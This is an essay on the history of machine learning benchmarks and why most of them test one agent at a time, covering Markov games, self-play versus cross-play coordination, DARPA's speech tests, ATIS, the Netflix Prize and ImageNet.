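# How machine learning came to test one agent at a time, and what that left out

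## What a benchmark is, and what changes when a second agent is present

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared task, with data or a simulated environment and a scoring rule, that many researchers use to compare their methods. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a skill from examples or trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. Since the late 1980s, researchers have mostly judged the field's progress by benchmark scores, and most of the influential benchmarks test one system at a time. The system might sort photographs or play a video game alone, and nothing else in the test learns or pursues a goal.

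Outside the test, a system usually has to deal with other people or programs. A self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, and a trading program buys from and sells to other traders. Researchers call such a system an agent, meaning that it observes and acts, and that its success depends on the results of its actions. When a second agent is present, the first agent's score also depends on what the second one does.

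### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks a benchmark into four parts, using MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, as its example. The learning problem is to name the digit from 0 to 9 shown in a small greyscale image. The dataset has two pieces, one for training and one for evaluation. The metric is accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly. The leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. The model at the top is the "state of the art", which means only that no other model has yet done better on this data by this metric. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, so researchers consider it solved.

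*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds a social condition, defining a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as its common way of comparing methods.

The piece that developers keep back from training and use only for scoring is the held-out test set. (The practice spread through the speech recognition tests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the late 1980s.) Its purpose is easy to see: a model could memorise every training image and still fail on the next digit somebody writes. What the test yields is an empirical error,

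R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n test images, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ counts, for instance, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What people want to know is the expected error, the average over all the images that the same source could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of the expected one. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

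Researchers have never kept strictly to these conditions. They test a model, adjust it, and test it again on the same examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, notes that this reuse on its face invalidates the statistical guarantee. Benchmarks worked anyway, and in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt attributes their success to the rankings they produce. A model's accuracy on one set of images poorly predicts its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models stays much the same. He does not extend this claim to newer benchmarks that combine many language tasks, where adding a weak model can change the order of the top ones.

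A high score can also be accurate and still be used to support the wrong claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Accuracy on MNIST is good evidence about reading isolated digits, but calling it evidence about "vision" needs a further argument. Raji and colleagues complain that researchers routinely skip that argument when they present a benchmark as a measure of something general.

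### From a dataset to an environment, and from one agent to two

When a model classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST, mistaking a 4 for a 9 doesn't change which image comes next. In a single-agent environment, the system's actions affect the next situation, but only one party learns or pursues goals, and everything else follows fixed rules. A multi-agent environment has two or more parties with goals, and each one's result depends on what the others do.

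The usual mathematical model of a single-agent environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions A. A transition rule T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action taken. A reward function R attaches a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and tries to make its expected discounted return as large as possible:

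r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a point scored ten steps from now is worth about 35% as much as a point scored now.

Every MDP has at least one optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat from any starting state. A single-agent environment therefore has a best possible score, even if nobody knows what it is, and we can sensibly compare two systems by which one scores closer to it.

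Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, objected that the MDP gives a "solipsistic" view, since any other agents in it can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.) He proposed the Markov game instead:

| | Markov decision process | Markov game with n agents |
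|---|---|---|
| States | S | S |
| Actions | A | A₁, …, Aₙ, one set for each agent |
| Next state depends on | s, a | s, a₁, …, aₙ |
| Reward | R(s, a) | Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), one function for each agent i |
| Aim | largest expected discounted return | the same, for each agent separately |

The states stay the same, but the action becomes a list with one entry per agent. The transition rule and the rewards both take the whole list as input.

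It is possible to get back from the game to the MDP, and the way back is the trick behind many single-agent tests. Suppose the second agent follows a policy π₂ that never changes, and write π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that it takes action a₂ in state s. Then the first agent can average the other one out:

T′(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s, a₁, a₂, s′), summing over every a₂

The same averaging works for the reward, and the result is an ordinary MDP in which the other agent is part of the environment. But T′ depends on π₂, so if the other agent is replaced or learns, the first agent faces a different MDP.

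Littman first thought of his model as a generalisation of the MDP. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he instead saw the MDP as a restriction of the model, a game in which the other player has only one choice in every state, because game theorists had studied the model as stochastic games since 1953, four years before the MDP appeared.

### Three kinds of game

How hard the second agent makes things depends on how the rewards relate. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Littman's example is rock, paper, scissors, with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

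| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In a shared-reward game all players receive the same reward. Two cars meet on a road without markings, and each keeps to its left or to its right. If both keep to the same hand they pass safely and score 1 each, and otherwise they block each other and score 0:

| | Keep left | Keep right |
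|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A textbook case has two friends who want to spend the evening together, though the row player prefers a Bach concert and the column player prefers Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

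Both lose if they go to different concerts, so they have a reason to coordinate, and they still disagree about where.

### Which side of the road

Suppose that in the driving game, agent A always keeps left and agent B always keeps right. The easiest way to test either of them is self-play, in which a system trains or plays with copies of itself. Each agent scores 1 with its own copy, which is the best score the game allows, so a leaderboard would show them tied for first place. But in cross-play, which pairs systems that trained separately, A and B score 0 together.

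A driver's score is meaningful only if we know its partner. A scores 1 with a car that keeps left and 0 with one that keeps right. If a share p of the other cars keeps left, A can expect a score of p and B a score of 1 − p, so A is the better driver when p is above one half and the worse one when it is below. An agent C that picks a side by coin toss at every encounter scores one half on average with any partner, including a copy of itself. C therefore ranks last on a self-play leaderboard, where A and B each score 1, but ahead of A on a road full of Bs, where A scores 0.

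Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, got this result from agents that learned to drive. Ten agents moved around a small grid, and each gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the group from scratch 20 times. Some runs ended with everyone on the left and others with everyone on the right. An agent did well among the partners it had trained with, but worse in a group with the opposite habit. The reward favored neither side, so this difference did not mean that training had gone wrong.

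Driving is a mild case because it offers only two conventions. In another of their experiments, one agent had to tell a second which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes, and agents that had trained separately could not communicate with each other.

Sometimes the strategy that scores best with a copy does worse with a stranger. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers score 1 and the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play favours a lever that scores 1, because choosing the tenth loses 0.1 when the partner is a copy. But two strangers that each settled on one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11, while two that both chose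 the tenth will score 0.9 every time, about eight times as much.

Real traffic is more complicated than the toy example, and some of the evidence counts against the example. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated driver that had learned from human driving in Boston. It reached its goal in 56% of Boston test scenes and in 42% of scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. When they mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, as in Boston, the figure rose only to 44%. Most of the drop therefore had other causes, and they point to differences such as lane widths and the layout of junctions.

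They also adapted the Boston driver to Singapore through self-play, in five separate runs, and then paired agents from different runs. The agents did as well with these partners as with copies of themselves, succeeding 94.3% of the time in both cases at the stage of training with the highest success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shared starting point, since every run began with the same driver, trained to imitate humans, and was penalized for straying far from it. That seems right to me, but it is an explanation after the fact.

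If this holds, shared human data can establish a convention before any test begins, making it less difficult for agents to coordinate with strangers. Some difficulty still remained here. The success rate fell below its self-play level when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human trips and could not react, perhaps because some merges rely on the other car responding by giving way.

A self-play score is the right one to report when an agent will work only with copies of itself. This could happen in a warehouse where one company builds every robot. But the score lacks construct validity when somebody reads it as a measure of how well the robot works with others in general.

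### What the second agent costs a benchmark

A benchmark needs a fixed target, but T′ changes each time another learning agent updates. Vinitsky explains in his lecture *What's happening in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that many learning methods store past experience and train on it again later, when the stored steps record how a partner used to behave. Methods that provably converge on an MDP often lose that guarantee when other agents are learning. The statistical case for the held-out test also weakens, because it depends on samples being drawn from one fixed distribution.

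Freezing the other agent gives a stable score, but the choice of opponent strongly affects the ranking. Littman's 1994 experiments showed this with a two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. One policy was trained by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Littman then held the policy fixed and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won no games against that challenger. A second Q-learning policy, trained against another learner, won 76.3% against the hand-written player, the best result of the four policies he tested. It also won no games against its own challenger.

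In two-player zero-sum games, a principled solution is to judge each policy by how it does against the opponent it scores worst against. In rock, paper, scissors, choosing each move one third of the time guarantees an average of 0 against anybody, and no other policy guarantees as much. Littman built a learning method on this idea. The better policy it learned won 37.5% of games against its challenger, while the Q-learning policies won none against theirs. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that self-play is safe in these games because, if it converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has this worst-case guarantee.

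A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Shared-reward and mixed-motive games can have several equilibria, and a policy from one may be useless in another. In the driving game, everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another. Some equilibria may also be better than others. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a hunting game in which an agent could collect a plant alone for 1 point, or catch a stag with its partner for 5 points each. Agents that learned together in the ordinary way did not learn to hunt together in any run.

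Even in zero-sum games, it may be impossible to rank systems from worst to best. Vinitsky starts with a player who chooses rock 30% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 40%. The best reply is to always play rock, the best reply to that is to always play paper, and the next is to always play scissors. Each new policy beats the one before it, so a chart of wins over the previous version would show steady progress, even though the fourth policy (scissors) loses to the second (rock). Hardt's defence of benchmarks rested on rankings that hold when the dataset changes, but these policies have no consistent ranking.

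Adding agents also increases the computation required. If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625. Testing 20 systems on a fixed dataset takes 20 runs, but testing each system with every other and with a copy of itself takes 210 pairings.

### Principle, convenience or cost

These difficulties suggest different reasons researchers might have left out the second agent, one of which is principle. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook on artint.info, calls it reasonable to treat other agents as part of nature if they will not change what they do in response to the agent's action. A researcher could also hold that a system must first master a static environment.

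Convenience is another possible reason. Littman wrote in 1994 that restricting himself to two-player zero-sum games "simplifies the mathematics" but rules out phenomena such as cooperation. He had hoped to handle the general case by his next deadline. In 2019 he wrote that it was still unclear whether that case could be meaningfully solved, which suggests that he had guessed well about where the difficulty lay. A third possible reason is that testing with a second agent takes more computing and requires finding suitable partners. If so, second agents should return to the tests as computing gets cheaper and partners become easier to find.

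The answer matters for AI safety, the research that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some hazards arise from the interaction of AI agents and may not appear when each agent is tested alone. These are called multi-agent risks. For example, two drivers with perfect scores may collide when they meet. If safety researchers took their tests, and their idea of what a test is, from a field that had already removed the second agent, they may have inherited the omission. Or they may have had their own reasons for starting with one agent. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at the history of the benchmarks.

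## DARPA's shared speech recognition tests

The first benchmark in machine learning was a set of handwritten characters on punch cards. By the late 1950s several American laboratories had methods for reading handwriting by computer, but each had tested its method only on its own samples, so nobody could say which worked best. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. This gave them 1,800 characters, each a grid of 12 by 12 black or white points.

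They then tried other people's methods on these characters. Woody Bledsoe and his colleague Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, reports that the same method recognised only 19.6% of the Bell Labs characters.

The low figure surprised Bledsoe, who asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, perhaps the first time anyone had split a dataset this way. After some tuning, the method read about 40% of the characters correctly, twice the Bell Labs figure and about half his original one.

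In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht describe how the cards were used next. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's split and got an error rate of 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7% and found that people misread 15.7% of the characters, so the coarse images were part of the problem. Researchers who had never worked together could now compare their results directly. Highleyman offered copies to anybody who would pay for duplication and postage, though he called the data an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies existed. Highleyman had left the field by 1963, and Hardt describes benchmarks as hibernating through the 1970s.

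### Pierce's letter and DARPA's answer

Speech recognition's lack of credibility with funders was a worse problem than its lack of comparable results. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter that compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) conclude that his attacks largely stopped funding until 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

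DARPA had little protection against the kind of salesmanship Pierce described. Its early policy in AI was to fund people rather than projects, and it gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Many of its managers could not assess the technical work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they learned what they could from speakers' body language and nervousness at project meetings.

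Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who had come from the National Security Agency, got speech research funded again in 1986 by promising to measure its results. (Koch and Peterson credit his colleague Allen Sears with the idea and Wayne with making it work.) Teams would compete on the same task, an outside body would supply the test, and every team would have to share its methods. This arrangement is now called the common task framework. The speech researcher Kenneth Church, quoted in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

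David Pallett ran the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. His *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the June 1988 round in enough detail to reconstruct the procedure.

The organisers first defined the task, which was to transcribe sentences that people read aloud, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. They even needed a rule for spelling, because one team's system printed "San Diego" as two words and the official word list had it as one.

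The shared corpus was a collection of recordings that Texas Instruments had made, and all the teams could train on the same part of it. For the test, Pallett's group chose 300 unused sentences from 12 speakers, and it held other recordings back for later years. Eight of the 12 speakers also appeared elsewhere in the corpus, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other people. This kept systems that were supposed to recognize strangers' speech from training on the test speakers' voices.

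Each team then ran its own system on the test sentences and scored the output with software from Pallett's group. By 1990 the teams were sending their answers back for scoring. They still ran the systems in their own laboratories, having promised not to alter them after seeing the test.

Koch and Peterson describe the first round, in March 1987, as a contest between a Carnegie Mellon University system built on hand-written rules and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN that learned the probabilities of sounds and words from recordings. Pallett's account shows that BBN tested on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers whose voices its system had learned, while Carnegie Mellon tested a month later on 100 different sentences from ten speakers. The statistical model won narrowly, but because the tests differed, the result is weak evidence about which approach was better. The model's clear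 win a year later, with five more teams taking part, is much better evidence because everyone used the same sentences.

Both rounds in 1987 also included "live talkers", people who travelled to each laboratory and spoke into a microphone. Their results were similar to those from the recordings. The visits took considerable effort, and the organisers dropped them in 1988. This probably made little difference to testing transcription, because the correct transcript is what the speaker said, regardless of how the listener responds.

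DARPA also paid for TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 short recordings from 630 Americans, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Its makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or speech and hearing impairments, but left them off the published disc.

### Counting wrong words

The standard score for transcription is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with the words the speaker read and counts the differences:

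WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words that the system replaced with another word, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker read. Suppose that somebody reads "list all the ships that are in the gulf" and the system prints "list the ships that are in on the golf":

| Speaker | list | all | the | ships | that | are | in | – | the | gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
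| System | list | – | the | ships | that | are | in | on | the | golf |
| Error | | missed | | | | | | added | | replaced |

The speaker read nine words and the system made three errors, so the error rate is 3/9, or 33%. The system also got seven of the nine words right, or 78%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the extra "on" counts as an error but doesn't replace any word the speaker said. For the same reason, a very bad system can have an error rate above 100%.

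Pallett gives figures that a researcher named Hunt considered typical of the October 1987 tests. Using a grammar that listed which words could follow each word, the best systems replaced 2.5% of the words, missed 1.5% and added 2.5%, for a total error rate of 6.5%. Without the grammar, the corresponding total was about 155%.

Hunt also found a flaw in the scoring. When most of the output is wrong, some of it matches the reference by luck, and the program counts many missed words as replaced ones. In one simulation the recogniser missed 26.9% of the words, but the program counted only 0.16% as missed. The bias almost disappeared for good systems (in one case the program estimated 2.46% added words when the true figure was 2.54%), so the ranking of the best systems was fairly reliable.

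The organisers kept making the speech harder, so later results can't be compared directly with the 6.5% of 1987. The tests of late 1992, which Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues documented, used sentences from the Wall Street Journal with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. By March 2000 the tests used telephone conversations, and NIST (2000) lists five research sites that took part. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared systems with people on six collections of speech. Even on clearly recorded, read speech, the machines often made more than ten times as many errors as the people.

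### The traveller in the recording

DARPA's next task was harder to fit into this scheme because it involved a conversation. In the Air Travel Information System, or ATIS, a person planned a trip by asking a computer about flights, fares and meals. To find out what people would ask, the organisers had people secretly stand in for the computer. Price described the method in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (1990). A volunteer received a scenario, such as a business trip to four cities for a client who enjoyed flying on different kinds of aircraft. The volunteer believed a machine was answering, but one hidden person typed up the speech and a second looked up the answers in an airline database. The researchers called them wizards, after the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*.

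The recordings contained real exchanges between two parties, but the organisers cut them into single questions for the test. Bates, Boisen and Makhoul describe the method in *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems*. For each question, the organisers wrote a database command that retrieved the smallest acceptable answer. A program then checked the system's answer against this reference answer and marked it right, wrong or missing. The first test, in June 1990, had 90 questions from four speakers.

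A question could enter the test only if it made sense alone and had one agreed answer. "Which of those flights are non-stop?" did not qualify, because a system would need to know which flights the speaker had just seen. The organisers also excluded speakers who were trying to trick the system. Only about 60% of the nearly 800 sentences in the training data were self-contained enough to be scored.

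Context still influenced the test questions after it had been cut out. In the June 1990 test, 23 of the 90 questions asked what an abbreviation or code meant. Bates and colleagues noted that many such questions arose because a code had appeared in an earlier answer, and that volunteers who got a full table of flight times had no reason to ask when a flight landed. What the traveller said next therefore depended on what the wizard had just shown. A real traveller might not have needed to ask about a code if the system printed "lunch" instead of "L", but in the test the system had to answer the question anyway. The recorded traveller could not react to the system being tested, just as the recorded cars in Wang and colleagues' driving tests could not give way.

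Price gave several reasons for automatic scoring. It kept people from biasing the results, knowingly or not, and from making mistakes when they were tired. It also let researchers use far more data, and anyone could repeat it. The obvious alternative was to time how long users took to finish a task, but users differ so much in skill that this could hide the differences between systems. These are good reasons, especially in a field that had lost its funding because outsiders did not trust its claims.

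Price acknowledged that the common evaluation ignored "all interactive aspects of systems". For example, a system that hears an unfamiliar word should probably ask the speaker about it, but the test could not give credit for asking because nobody was there to reply.

In this early case, researchers removed the other party so that a machine could do the scoring, though they did not argue that conversation was unimportant. Bates and colleagues expected to add harder classes of question later, and by November 1992 the official tests included questions that relied on earlier ones, but the questions still came from recordings. In *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues called for tests of whether these systems helped people solve problems, and tried out some procedures of their own. In December 1993 the organisers were still reporting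 the share of recorded questions that a system failed to answer correctly.

### Monoculture or common ground

Koch and Peterson think that tests of this kind changed what AI researchers regarded as progress. They describe the field before 1987 as a "protoscience" of rival camps that could not agree on what intelligence was or how to judge a theory of it. Benchmarks let researchers skip that argument, but DARPA chose the problems, and accuracy came to outweigh qualities such as simplicity or ease of explanation. Machine learning papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made it easy to see which methods learned from little data. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced those plots.

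Koch and Peterson call the eventual result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. If researchers can win attention only by beating the best score, the safest career choice is to improve the leading method slightly. They base this history on archives and 45 interviews, including some with the DARPA and NIST staff who introduced the tests. They also tracked five families of methods through 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, the year after such a network won the ImageNet contest for classifying photos. Work on the other families stayed roughly flat while the field as a whole grew.

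Benchmarks alone are unlikely to explain the change, because researchers had been competing on them for 25 years by then, and Koch and Peterson say several families of methods did well in the 1990s and 2000s. Their explanation also includes graphics chips, very large datasets and technology companies' money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later statement of the thesis, describes a feedback loop in which accuracy scores favoured large networks, and researchers relied even more on the scores because those networks were hard to understand. This seems to fit the dates better. Neither version shows whether benchmarks pushed out research on several interacting agents, because the paper counts compare methods, not the settings in which people tested them.

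There is also a strong case for what DARPA did. Before 1987, linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". Good results on a shared test won the method the acceptance that years of debate had not. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, has argued that the tests, designed as a safeguard against fraud, also lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between researchers. Some laboratories took part without DARPA money. Others had complained that the tests were like "being in first grade again", but researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

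The statistician David Donoho went further in 2017, concluding that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied the common task framework systematically (quoted in Campolo 2025, *State-of-the-Art*). This may well be true, but it does not show that the framework caused the success. Such tests are easiest to run where each example has a clear right answer and there is plenty of recorded data, and those conditions also make a problem easier for machine learning. Conversation lacked clear right answers, so the ATIS organisers had to discard much of it before they could apply the framework.

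### Beyond speech

Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's authority and money with making the framework the norm in AI research. David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), also helped. In 1987, the year of the first DARPA speech tests, he began sharing datasets over the internet. He wanted to compare his methods with a rival approach, and thought it "ridiculous" that nobody offered such a service. His collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which now has more than 500 datasets.

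Aha chose a simple format in which each example is a list of attributes and their values, so a stranger could easily download a dataset and try a new method on it the same day. The format also suited problems such as naming the species of an iris from its measurements, where the flower does not react to the answer. By 1995 there was a backlash. At a workshop that Aha helped to organise, the researcher Lorenza Saitta complained that the repository let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements to existing methods.

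In 1992, DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of workshops on document search built around shared language tasks and data.

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, took over the funding agency's role by offering $1 million to anybody who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films and withheld about three million others. It used half of the withheld ratings to score entries on a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it after two researchers identified some of the supposedly anonymous customers, which led to lawsuits and a federal inquiry.

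A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% mark in June 2009 and won the prize. Its entry combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. The contest also relied on ratings already on file, so no entry, however accurate, could change what a customer watched next, which is the purpose of a recommendation. Netflix had started streaming in 2007, and by the end of the contest it could see when people paused a film, gave up on it or went straight to another. Predicting how many stars they would give a DVD had become much less important to the company.

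## ImageNet and the fixed dataset

While Netflix was running its contest, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was building a dataset that became far more influential. Li, who joined Princeton University in 2007, wanted computers to recognise ordinary objects in photographs. Programs at the time relied on hand-designed pattern detectors, perhaps one for a cat's pointed ears and another for a dog's floppy ones. Li thought the field needed many more labelled examples. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a history and critique of the project, reports that senior colleagues advised her against it and federal funders rejected her proposals.

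### Fourteen million photographs

Li's group took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree by meaning. A chair is a kind of seat, a seat is a kind of furniture, and so on up to "entity". For each noun, the group collected candidate pictures from image search engines. These engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the group also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated its queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

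Many of the image search results did not show the category searched for, and there were millions of them, too many for a few students to check. The group paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check them. Each worker saw the definition of a category and a batch of pictures, and marked the pictures that fit the definition. Several workers judged each picture, and the group kept it only if a convincing majority agreed. Telling a Burmese cat from other cats is harder than spotting a cat, so the group first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, then estimated how many votes the remaining pictures needed. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues later checked 1,500 test pictures labelled in this way and found five errors (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

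The first version of ImageNet came out in 2009 with over three million pictures. LabelMe, an earlier collection, had 37,000, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

This scale was affordable because labelling each picture meant answering a separate yes-or-no question, which a stranger could do without knowing who had taken the photograph or what anybody wanted it for. DARPA's organisers had to remove the traveller from a conversation to get questions that a program could score. Li's group didn't need this step because it started with pictures that were already on the web.

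### The yearly contest

Few researchers used ImageNet at first. Li's group presented it on a poster at a conference in Miami Beach, and in 2010 started an annual contest to attract more users. The contest followed the common task framework of DARPA's speech tests. It was much larger than its closest predecessor, the PASCAL contest, which had 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures that year. ImageNet's had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Teams could check their progress on a validation set of another 50,000 labelled pictures. The organisers withheld the labels for the test set, which had 100,000 pictures in most years. Teams sent their answers to a server and got the results when the competition closed.

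The scoring rule had to allow for a shortcut in the labelling. Naming every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture had only one official label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore let each program make five guesses and counted a mistake only if all five missed the label. The share of mistakes is the top-five error:

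error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

N is the number of test pictures, Cᵢ is the official label of picture i, and cᵢⱼ is the program's jth guess for that picture, with j running from 1 to 5. The function d is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, so the smallest of the five values is 0 if any guess is right. The organisers also tried a score that counted only the first guess, and one that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, and from 2012 the organisers used only the top-five error.

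| Year | Winner | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% |

AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned its own pattern detectors from the pictures, using graphics chips that made so much computation practical. The organisers had changed 90 of the categories that year to add more dog breeds, so its result is not exactly comparable with those from 2011. It is better compared with the 2012 runner-up, which used hand-designed features on the same pictures and had an error of 26.2%.

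In 2017, the contest's last year, the winning team combined the answers of several networks and got the error down to 2.25%, with five guesses allowed per picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts a trained person's error at about 5%, and people sometimes called the later programs "superhuman". *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), the winning team's paper, also gives results for its strongest single network, tested on a single central crop of each validation picture. That network's error was 4.47% with five guesses and 18.68% with one.

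### How one contest became a norm

The contest almost immediately changed what computer vision researchers built. In 2013 it drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used networks like AlexNet. In 2014 nearly all of the 36 teams did.

Researchers also began to use ImageNet outside the contest. Anyone could download the validation pictures with their labels and score a new method at any time, and most papers reported results on those pictures rather than on the hidden test set. Software packages soon included code for this. People without much computing power could start with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and move a promising design to ImageNet later.

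ImageNet then became a starting point for other tasks. A network that has learned to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart has also learned to detect edges, textures and shapes. Researchers could adjust such a pretrained network to a new task with far fewer examples. In the 2014 contest for locating objects in a scene, most teams in the track that allowed outside data also trained on the classification pictures. One team's score rose from 32.0% to 35.4% when it did so. Since a better ImageNet network could be expected to improve results on other tasks, even people with no interest in classifying ImageNet's pictures had a reason to follow the ranking.

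Researchers came to expect a gain on a benchmark as the justification for a new method. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Hardt, call this expectation the "iron rule" of machine learning. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch explained how it affects the choice of data. A researcher may know of a dataset that fits the problem better, he said, but a paper needs a widely recognised one to seem legitimate.

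In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues used a public catalogue called Papers With Code to measure how unevenly papers on the same task, such as face recognition, used the available datasets. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, as economists do for income. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

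Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In half of the task communities, at least 57.8% of papers did so. The corresponding figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language research. Most communities created more datasets than they imported, but they used the imported ones more. Eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers, according to Communications of the ACM. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. If CIFAR-10 and its sister dataset were included, seven institutions would account for over half.

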